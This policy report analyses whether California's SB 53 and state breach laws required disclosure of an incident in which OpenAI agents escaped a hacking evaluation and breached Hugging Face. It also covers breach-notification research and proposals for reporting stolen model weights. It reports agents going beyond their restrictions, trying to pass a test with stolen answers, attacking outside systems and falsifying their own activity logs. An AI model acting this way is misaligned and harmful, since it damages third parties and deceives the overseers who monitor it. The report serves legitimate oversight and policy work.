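KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. A group of state attorneys general said the breach lasted days, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Both accounts could be right if the burst of actions was part of a longer intrusion.

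The agents obtained working credentials and reached Hugging Face's production database, which supports its live service. When KQED reported on the case in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' or partners' data.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents | May 2026 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | By mid-July |
| Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it | By July 16 |
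| Hugging Face publishes its account | July 16 |
| OpenAI says that its models were responsible | July 21 |
| Outside researchers publish their findings | Late August |

Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it with the test. By July 21 the two companies were working together on a fuller account, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The public accounts do not show when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena list this among the questions a better reporting law should require companies to answer, along with how OpenAI found the problem and whether it had seen earlier warning signs.

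The San Francisco news site Mission Local partly answers the last question, reporting that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside researchers, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of what OpenAI knew.

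### Applying the four categories

Three of the categories clearly did not apply. The weights and loss-of-control clauses require death or injury, and nobody reported either. The definition of catastrophic risk covers an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer's control, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

The deception clause is harder, and Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions one at a time. The first was whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, which was unclear in July. The agents had got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may have used every available method without hiding anything.

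The researchers' report in late August made deception much easier to show. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and agents falsified some records of their own activity. A developer relies on such records to monitor its models, so falsifying them looks like deception aimed at that monitoring. The clause refers to "deceptive techniques" and does not mention intent. OpenAI could still argue that a model cannot intend to deceive, but if the clause required proof of a human-like state of mind, it might never apply to a model.

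Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably took place outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive the company or attack a real business. But KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's text better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. If every safety test were exempt, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything a model did before release by calling the work a test.

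The last condition is that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They reasoned that most improvements in AI models make autonomous hacking somewhat more dangerous, and that an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

A good argument on the other side is that the law's test is the risk of a future disaster, so the limited damage in this case does not settle the matter. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without being told to, and a similar group could do far more damage to a hospital or power company. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reported that OpenAI said in August that its upcoming model Astra had reached a safety threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated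 cyberattacks on its own. That assessment concerned Astra's abilities and not the July attack, but it makes the attack harder to dismiss as a curiosity.

The law also does not specify a baseline for "materially increased." If the baseline is what OpenAI believed before the test, an unexpected attack on a real company seems to show a material increase. If the baseline is other leading models, OpenAI could answer that those models might have done the same.

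OpenAI had a reasonable case for not reporting in July. The August findings made the case for reporting considerably stronger, though a court could still rule either way on whether risk had increased. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to resolve such questions before filing a report, even though reports are meant to produce the information needed to answer them.

The state might not have learned much from a mandatory report. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 21, California's deadline would have been August 5, two weeks after the company published an account with more detail than the short statement the law requires. A report might have been more useful if the reporting duty had covered the irregular activity in May, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

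### The case for a narrow rule

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before the researchers published their findings about falsified records. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

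That defense has some merit. AI companies face constant attacks, and their models often misbehave in small ways during tests. If developers had to report every case, the office could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss a serious one. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, also expects the reports to give policymakers the information they need to improve the law.

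But the Hugging Face intrusion was hardly a routine cybersecurity incident. A rule that excludes it will produce very little of that information, because events that kill people or cause $1 billion in damage usually become known without a reporting law. The office's argument is a good reason to exclude minor incidents, but a threshold could do that without requiring an injury. Some cases would still be close. Under the original RAISE Act, which listed models acting on their own and did not require deception, OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

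State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Wiener's claim is plausible because the bill's list of safety incidents was almost identical to the one in the original RAISE Act, but he made the claim while running for Congress partly on his AI safety record.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Developers decide for themselves whether an incident qualifies. If they send no reports, the office can't easily tell whether nothing happened or the developers read the law narrowly.

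The emergency office's opinion does not bind the attorney general, who enforces the law. Attorneys general have other ways to get information. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI in August, as City & State PA (2026) reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and had served a subpoena by October 2, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

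Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The complaint also accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A claim about misleading statements can succeed even if OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. But officials issue a subpoena only after they learn of an incident, and they knew of this one because the companies had published accounts of it.

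### State breach law when the intruder is software

State breach law could also have applied to the same intrusion if the agents obtained certain kinds of personal information. If they copied email addresses with readable passwords from Hugging Face's own account records, Hugging Face would probably have to notify its Californian users. If they copied a customer's private dataset containing named patients' diagnoses, Hugging Face would have to tell the customer, which would then have to notify the patients.

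The duties would probably divide the same way on Modal, where the customer whose software the agents entered would notify the people affected and Modal might have to notify the customer.

California requires notice when an "unauthorized person" has acquired the information. A company would have a weak argument that this excludes data taken by software because software is not a person. Criminals have used programs to copy data automatically for decades, and nobody supposes that this frees the victim from its duty to notify. In this case the agents were running on behalf of OpenAI, which as a company is a person in the legal sense. It shouldn't matter that OpenAI's staff did not want the data, because the duty depends on whether the acquisition was unauthorized, not on motive.

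Motive matters in states with a risk-of-harm test. The agents were looking for test answers, and OpenAI could confirm that it had deleted any personal records they had copied. Under Oklahoma's law, Hugging Face would have a fairly strong argument that fraud was unlikely. It could not use that argument in California. New York's exemption for accidental disclosures would not help either, because the agents had no permission to see the data.

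OpenAI would probably have no duties under the breach statutes, which apply to those who own or hold the data, not to the intruder. If copied records remained on OpenAI's machines, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI was now maintaining data that belonged to Hugging Face and had to notify Hugging Face immediately. This would be an unusual use of a rule written for suppliers, though the wording might allow it.

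The fact that the intruder was software matters much more in criminal law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told KQED that the same acts by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law generally requires an intentional act, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's users might therefore be entitled to a breach notice even if nobody had committed a crime.

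### Who heard about other intrusions by AI agents

After the Hugging Face case, the public learned of incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

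Government systems were among those affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to a November report in Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". An Anthropic model also filed applications on the US State Department's visa website.

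| System affected | When | Who found out, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | By mid-July 2026 | Hugging Face detected it by July 16; OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21 |
| German website | May 2026 | The public, through Reuters, in September |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | The Australian government, in September |
| US State Department visa form | May and August 2026 | The department, from Anthropic, on October 8 |

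Anthropic told the State Department about two weeks after learning what its model had done, so most of the five-month delay passed before Anthropic noticed. In the Medicare case, the available dates do not show how much of the three-month gap came before OpenAI discovered the breach.

None of these events seems to have involved a death or injury, so California's law would have required a report only if a model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed an increased catastrophic risk. The report would have gone to an office in California, which could decide whether to pass it on to the US government. The law does not require the developer to tell the Australian agency or the owner of the German website. The developer may be the only one that knows about an intrusion, and an organization that has not noticed it cannot fix the weakness that allowed it or warn the people whose records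 it holds.

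## Whether breach notification achieves its aims

Supporters of breach notification argue that it lets people protect themselves when their data is stolen, gives companies a reason to improve their security, and helps officials warn other likely victims and learn how attacks happen. Researchers have tested these claims on thefts of personal data, with mixed results, but apparently not on thefts of model weights.

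### Identity theft before and after the laws

States passed their notification laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using identity theft complaints made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. It uses 800 observations, one for each of the 50 states in each half-year, and adjusts for national trends, lasting differences between states, unemployment, income and other fraud. It finds that adopting a law reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

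The evidence for that figure is less solid than it looks. In an earlier version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues estimated a reduction of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When they used complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant.

The study also cannot show why complaints fell. People may have frozen their credit files, or companies may have lost less data. Many victims never complain to the FTC, and a new law might raise awareness of identity theft and prompt more complaints, which would hide part of the benefit. The result did hold when the researchers adjusted for newspaper coverage of identity theft. A national company that improved its security because of California's law would also have protected people in states without such a law, so comparing states may understate the effect.

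*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) extended the data to 2020 and tested individual provisions. For states that adopted a provision, Kesari combined other states into an artificial comparison state with a similar history of identity theft reports, then measured how far reports in the two diverged after adoption.

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
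| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit bureaus | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying people | −9.3% |
| Right to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the thief has the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches unlikely to cause harm | +4.9% |

These effects may overlap, because a state can adopt several provisions at once. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which used a simpler regression and data up to 2015, also found that notifying regulators and credit bureaus reduces identity theft. But as Kesari acknowledges, its findings on deadlines, encryption rules and harm exemptions were the opposite. The finding about regulators is therefore better supported than the others. Now that every state has a basic law, researchers can no longer compare states with and without one.

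### What people do after a notice

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 RAND survey of 2,038 US adults. Of these, 26% remembered receiving a breach notice in the previous year. Among people who had ever received one, 44% already knew about the breach, typically from the news or another company. Most (62%) said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring.

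Company records can be less encouraging. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by the ChoicePoint breach used the free credit monitoring, according to a press report cited by Romanosky and colleagues. The RAND survey counted only people who remembered a notice, and those who acted on one are probably more likely to remember it. People who use credit monitoring also still have to respond themselves, because it alerts them to suspicious activity but doesn't stop it.

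People seem more willing to take a simple step, such as changing their passwords. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023) cites a survey in which 88% of breach victims said they had done so.

A notice may also limit the damage after identity theft has occurred. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) compared identity theft victims who had been told of a breach with victims who had not, and found that those who had been told often had lower costs. Because the comparison included only victims, it cannot show whether notices prevent identity theft. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. In the RAND survey, for example, people with more education and higher incomes were more likely to remember a breach.

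### Whether companies improve their security

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes two pressures that might lead a company to invest in security, the fear of losing customers and the fear of being sued. The pressure from customers seems weak. In the RAND survey, only 11% of respondents stopped dealing with the company after a breach, and 77% were highly satisfied with its response.

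Investors react more strongly when a company has hidden an attack than when it has disclosed one. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, studied attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015, comparing those the companies disclosed with those they withheld until someone else discovered them. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a hidden attack came to light. They concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, and estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance of one.

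The study could include only hidden attacks that eventually came out, and those still secret might be more or less serious. Some of the 3.6% loss could be a penalty for the secrecy, although the researchers tried to adjust for this. A loss of 0.7% is modest, since many share prices move that much on an ordinary day. A manager might reasonably decide that avoiding it does not justify an expensive security program. *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) suggests that some companies may accept the risk and buy insurance.

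Two studies of whether breach notification laws reduce breaches contradict each other. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no reduction in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, especially at companies that relied on sensitive customer data. Both studies used the laws' different adoption dates to compare companies or states before and after adoption.

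Breach counts are a poor measure of security because a notification law reveals breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Greenwood and Vaaler could therefore have missed a real improvement. The fall found by Kim and colleagues is more convincing for the same reason, unless companies had become better at finding reasons not to report. Kim and colleagues also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialized in information technology and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls. This evidence of effort does not depend on counting breaches. The laws probably improve security at some companies, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

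### Delay and deadlines

A notice is less useful if the thief has had months to use the data. *Cyber Breach Disclosures Still Take More Than a Month* (Dissent, 2021) reports an Audit Analytics study in which listed companies took an average of 53 days, and a median of 37, to disclose a breach after discovering it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse measured the delay from the breach itself for 13,729 breaches reported between 2020 and 2025. The most common delay was 91 to 180 days, and 7% took more than a year. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten the time a company takes to notice the intruder.

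Kesari's estimate that deadlines reduce identity theft by 9.3% deserves some caution. Before the law changed, the comparison states matched the real ones less well, on average, for deadlines than for any other provision tested. The estimate also combines deadlines of different lengths, mostly 45, 60 or 90 days, so it can't show whether 30 days works better than 60. The 30-day limits in California and New York are too recent for this kind of study.

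Companies can meet fixed deadlines if they prepare. IAPP's *Are organizations meeting their notification obligations when timelines are specified?* reports that the vast majority did, and that late notices usually missed the deadline by one to two weeks. But the data came from users of commercial incident-management software, who were presumably better prepared than most.

### What officials learn

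Kesari argues that telling regulators and credit bureaus helped because they have more expertise and resources than the average consumer, but the study could not show what they did with the reports. Connecticut's attorney general received 1,830 breach notices in 2025 and sent 63 warning letters about delays, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Attorney General Releases 2025 CTDPA Enforcement Report*. Such letters may make companies report sooner, but they do not warn other companies about an attack.

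Officials need to know how the intruder got in before they can give that kind of warning, and companies increasingly leave this out of their notices. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) found no information about the attack in 45% of notices in 2023, 65% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reported that 24% of notices explained the method in the first half of 2026, a record low. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse read the letters available for 1,647 breaches in 2025 and found a specific method, such as phishing, in 17%. Many of the others mentioned only "suspicious activity".

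Short, vague letters to consumers are defensible, because a driver needs to know that a thief has her license number, not which software flaw the thief used. The same reasoning doesn't justify vague reports to officials, who could use the technical details without publishing them.

Lawyers are one reason these details are scarce. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often direct the response to a breach in ways meant to keep the findings confidential. After the 2019 theft of data on 100 million Capital One customers, a federal court ordered the company to give its investigators' report to the people suing it. Lawyers responded by further limiting what investigators put in writing, according to GCN (2022). As a result, a breached company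 may have no written list of what to fix, and a regulator may have no report to request.

A duty to report breaches will not produce useful information if companies avoid creating it. Lawyers have reason to discourage frank reports, because their job is to protect the client and such a report could cost the client millions of dollars in court. This conflicts with the need for useful information, although interviews cannot show how often the secrecy leads to another breach.

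### Too many notices

In one year, companies sent Washington State residents just over 11.6 million breach notices, more than the state's population, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Data breach notices sent to Washingtonians over past year exceed state's population*. In a national Identity Theft Resource Center survey of 1,040 consumers, 80% had received a notice in the past year. NetSec.news' *ITRC Reports Record Number of U.S. Data Breaches in 2025* lists the reasons people in that survey gave for doing nothing: 48% cited fatigue, 46% felt helpless, 42% thought the breach was not serious, and 36% suspected that the notice was a scam.

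Kesari's result for states without a harm exemption fits this objection, since people may stop reading important notices if companies must also send them about harmless breaches. The extra notices might instead have prompted more victims to complain without any increase in identity theft, although Kesari found little evidence for this. Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite result, which makes it hard to rely on either study.

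One reply to the concern about notice fatigue is that people don't need to respond to every notice, since a credit freeze set up after one breach also helps after the next. Another is that fatigue is a reason to send consumers fewer letters but not to tell officials less, since an agency with enough staff can read thousands of reports.

### Stolen weights

Telling users that a model's weights were stolen mostly doesn't help them protect themselves, because they can't make the stolen copy less dangerous by changing a password or freezing an account. Businesses that rely on the model's refusals are a partial exception. Stolen weights make the original model easier to attack, so these businesses could add their own checks.

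The claim that breach notification improves security applies only weakly to the theft of model weights. A developer already has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, but it would not bear most of the harm if a thief used them to attack hospitals. Public disclosure could add pressure from investors, but probably little from customers, since most stay with a company even after it loses their own data. A confidential report would create no public pressure, so it would improve security only if the agency receiving it could investigate or impose penalties.

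The study of hidden attacks is a good reason not to rely on voluntary reports. Outsiders would rarely discover a theft of model weights, and developers would most want to hide the most damaging thefts. A clear duty to report may also change managers' behavior. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade shares based on an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when they had more discretion.

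The claim about officials applies best to AI providers. An agency could tell other developers how the intruders got in, ask a cloud company that several developers use to check its systems, and alert intelligence services to watch for use of the stolen model. These steps might prevent another theft, though they would not recover the weights.

Kesari's 9.6% is not an estimate of that benefit, because state regulators deal with fraud against consumers and stolen models have no equivalent of a credit bureau. The agency would also need staff who understood the technology and a report that explained the attack. With so few frontier developers, it would not receive too many reports, but researchers would have too few cases to measure whether reporting worked.

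### Stolen training data

All three claims can apply to training data, but whether a notice helps someone protect themselves depends on what the thief took.

| Stolen material | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' Social Security numbers | The workers | Freeze their credit files |
| Passwords in coding records | The account owners | Change the passwords |
| Recorded interviews | The people recorded | Watch for impersonation, but not change their face or voice |
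| Private conversations | The people in them | Prepare for embarrassment or blackmail |
| Unreleased test questions | The company that owns them | Write new questions |
| Licensed books | The publisher | Look for pirated copies and consider a lawsuit |

The Mercor breach may have exposed several kinds of data at once. An expert whose Social Security number was in the files could freeze their credit within minutes of reading the notification letter. If the thieves also had a video of the expert's job interview, as they claimed, the letter would offer much less protection.

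Officials could use a report about any of these thefts to warn other data-labeling firms. The best argument for notifying the person in the video may be what Romanosky and colleagues describe as a "right to know", which none of these studies can test. It means that people should hear when a company has lost their information, whether or not they can do anything about it.

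## Extending the duty to report to weights and training data

State AI laws do not require a report when someone steals model weights and nobody is hurt, and breach statutes cover stolen training data only if it contains certain personal details. Between June and December 2026, legislators, researchers and one AI company proposed changes to American reporting rules. Most were reacting to AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems, so some of the proposals do not cover people who break in and steal a model.

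### What California is considering

On August 3, 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

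The definition closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion. It does not fit the theft of OpenAI's own weights, because that confidential information belongs to the developer, not a third party. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, but the stated purpose was to stop models from bypassing internal controls. Better security might also prevent some thefts by people, but it would not make those thefts reportable.

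Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. The objection is fair for continuous monitoring but much weaker for a duty to report stolen weights, which costs a company very little until it discovers a theft.

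California published its own recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting alongside mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown. It does not specify which additional incidents should be reported.

Assembly Bill 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, is more specific. The table compares it with the present law and draws on Bauer-Kahan's official summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the bill, *RTFB* (2026).

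| | SB 53 now | Assembly Bill 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 50 | One |
| Loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
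| Usual deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |

The official summary does not mention stolen weights, and none of the changes in the table would clearly cover them. Lowering the catastrophic threshold from 50 people to one would not affect the clause on weights, which already requires only one death or injury. A theft that hurts nobody still falls outside that clause. A developer also does not lose control of its model, in the sense of last summer's incidents, when a human spy copies the weights.

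To require reports of thefts that cause no physical harm, the legislature would have to amend the weights clause. The simplest amendment would delete the words "that results in death or bodily injury". But the clause covers unauthorized access and modification as well as copying, so the deletion would also require a report whenever someone accessed the weights without permission, even if they copied and changed nothing.

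Other parts of the bill could reveal a theft. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large developers, and one of them might hear about it. The state's emergency office could also order developers to disclose information about a critical safety incident, although a developer could argue that a theft without injuries doesn't qualify.

Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects changes to fix some technical problems. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes the state attorney general calling the bill "vitally needed". The legislature can take up the bill in January 2027. Newsom will have left office by the time it could pass, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

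### Harm, copying, access or near miss

The most important choice for a drafter is how much has to go wrong before a developer owes a report.

| Trigger | Where something like it exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The theft injures someone | Present state AI laws | The report comes after the damage |
| Someone copied the weights | Laws on stolen guns and dangerous germs | A developer may be unable to confirm the copying |
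| Someone could have copied the weights | New York's original RAISE Act, in part | More false alarms |
| An attack nearly succeeded | Aviation safety | Many more reports |

Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should cover model theft and loss of control "even in the absence of harm". Other American laws require reports of theft or loss whether or not anyone has been hurt. A laboratory that loses a germ or toxin on a federal list of dangerous ones must tell the government immediately, and a licensed gun dealer must report a theft within 48 hours of discovering it.

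A gun dealer can discover a theft by counting the guns in the shop, but a developer whose weights someone copied still has all its files, and the thief may have deleted the logs. If the law required a report only after a developer confirmed copying, the developers that keep the worst records would report least. Requiring a report when a developer reasonably believes its weights were copied avoids this problem, because an intruder's control of an account that can open the weights is enough to justify that belief.

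A wider trigger brings more false alarms, which could overwhelm a small office, but the number of notices seems manageable if the law covers only a few companies. If ten frontier developers each sent a notice every week, the office would receive 520 a year, less than a third of the breach notices that Connecticut's attorney general received in 2025. A drafter could reduce the number further by excluding failed attacks and weights that anyone may download.

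The office would still need a way to sort what it received. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list how to sort incident information among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law trusts companies to manage risks and gives the government some power to check on them, an approach the report traces to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

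*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) goes further and counts events that could have caused harm. Applied to weights, this might include an intruder who needed only one more password to reach them when the security team noticed. Such cases are useful because they show which defenses failed before the weights were stolen. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and the program collects near misses that would otherwise go unreported.

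A near miss is not urgent enough to report within 72 hours if the intruder is gone and the weakness is fixed. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters, and would let companies combine and anonymize some of these reports. A developer could therefore report each actual or suspected theft individually and summarize near misses every three months.

Arnold and Llerena also propose a more general test, under which an event qualifies if it would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures would all qualify. A theft of leading weights is plainly a security failure, but the test is harder to apply to smaller events because a developer would have to guess what officials already believe. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the list by regulation, which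 would give developers clearer instructions and let the agency drop events it had come to understand well. Developers might worry that the agency would keep adding items, so Arnold and Llerena recommend that legislators define this power narrowly.

### Developers, hosts and suppliers

The state AI laws put the duty on the developer alone, and Assembly Bill 1 would likewise cover only companies that train the most advanced models. The developer knows what the model can do and how much damage a thief could cause with it. But if the weights are on rented machines, the cloud company may detect the intruder first.

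One option is to copy the division of duties in breach law, where a company that holds someone else's data tells the owner, and the owner tells everyone else who must be notified. A host that suspected a theft of weights would have to tell the developer, regardless of their contract. This would cost little, and the government would get a single report from the company best able to write it. However, passing reports from company to company causes delay, as the chain of companies involved in the Fireworks thefts showed.

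The alternative is to require the host to report to the government too, as European cloud companies probably must. A host could object that it does not look inside its customers' files and so cannot tell which ones hold a frontier model. Developers could solve this by labeling the storage that holds covered weights. The label would also help an intruder find the weights, so it should probably be an entry in the host's own restricted records rather than a folder name.

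If both companies reported, the office would receive two accounts of the same theft. This would be a minor drawback, since a shared case number would link the accounts. Differences between them might also be informative, for example if the host had warned the developer a week before the developer claimed to have learned of the theft.

Data suppliers seldom hold weights, but they can hold information that helps someone reach a model, as Mercor did in the Mythos case. A supplier can't reasonably be expected to judge which of its client's secrets might help an intruder, so it makes more sense to require it to tell the client what was taken. The client can then assess whether its models are exposed.

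A computing threshold also determines which developers must report. The lower threshold in Assembly Bill 1 would cover more developers, including some whose models are less capable than those anyone can download. Stealing such a model adds little danger, so a lower threshold works best with an exemption for weights that would give a thief no capabilities beyond those of publicly available models.

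### Which office should receive the report

California's incident reports go to its emergency office. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to publish a yearly anonymous summary of incidents, according to the California State Assembly analysis of July 2025. An attorney general can investigate and sue, which gives a developer a stronger reason to obey the law but also gives its lawyers a reason to reveal as little as possible. An emergency office is better suited to sending warnings, provided it has staff who understand AI security.

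Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting will burden society and bring little of the benefit if the information stays in a state agency with limited authority. They expect the federal government to lead on national security, for which states often lack the expertise and resources. The clearest example is a suspected theft by a foreign intelligence service, since a state emergency office cannot watch for the stolen model overseas. They also criticize some state laws for restricting the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of models.

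Congress has not yet created an obvious federal body to receive these reports. CISA has experience with reports of cyber attacks, but its mandatory reporting rule is unfinished. Three larger proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous models. The news site Transformer compared the proposals on December 4, 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

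| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

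None of the three proposals is law. A Commerce regulator that had already evaluated a model would be a sensible office to notify if the model were stolen, because the regulator would know what the model could do. The evaluators in the SAFE AI draft might learn of a theft before anyone filed a report, but most of that draft's measures would not start for 18 months. It is unclear whether the liability rule would apply to theft, since a thief who orders a stolen model to attack a hospital intends the result.

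If developers reported only to a federal office, that office might do nothing with the reports, because administrations differ in how much they want to regulate AI. Sending a copy to the state would provide a check, but the report could then leak from the state too. The state's copy might therefore contain only the date and the names of the developer and the model until the developer had fixed the weakness.

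The receiving office should also be able to pass warnings on. Arnold and Llerena want the government to have the power to alert vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. If intruders reached one developer's weights through a cloud provider, the office could, without naming the developer, tell the provider's other customers to check their machines. Arnold and Llerena add that the EU's AI Office will soon hold information useful to Americans, and that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries once both sides have agreed on how to protect it.

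### Setting the deadline

The deadlines in use or under discussion run from one hour to 15 days. An hour makes sense when a model is attacking a hospital and somebody might still stop it. An extra day makes less difference once a thief has a complete copy of the weights, because nobody can retrieve it. But a developer may discover a theft partway through, since a patient thief might need weeks to send out the whole file. The same intruder may also be inside another developer's systems. These are good reasons to prefer a deadline of one to three days over two weeks.

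Arnold and Llerena would let developers delay many reports so that their staff can concentrate on stopping the incident. In these cases, they suggest that the developer send a simple notice first and a thorough report after resolving the incident, or earlier if officials ask. A one-page notice should not take an engineer away from the repair for long.

A deadline that runs from suspicion invites disputes about when the suspicion began. Suppose an alert goes off on Monday, an analyst decides on Wednesday that it looks serious, and the head of security agrees on Friday. A developer that reports the following Monday would have met a 72-hour deadline counted from Friday but missed one counted from Wednesday. It would also have an incentive to leave such decisions to managers who respond slowly, so that the deadline starts later.

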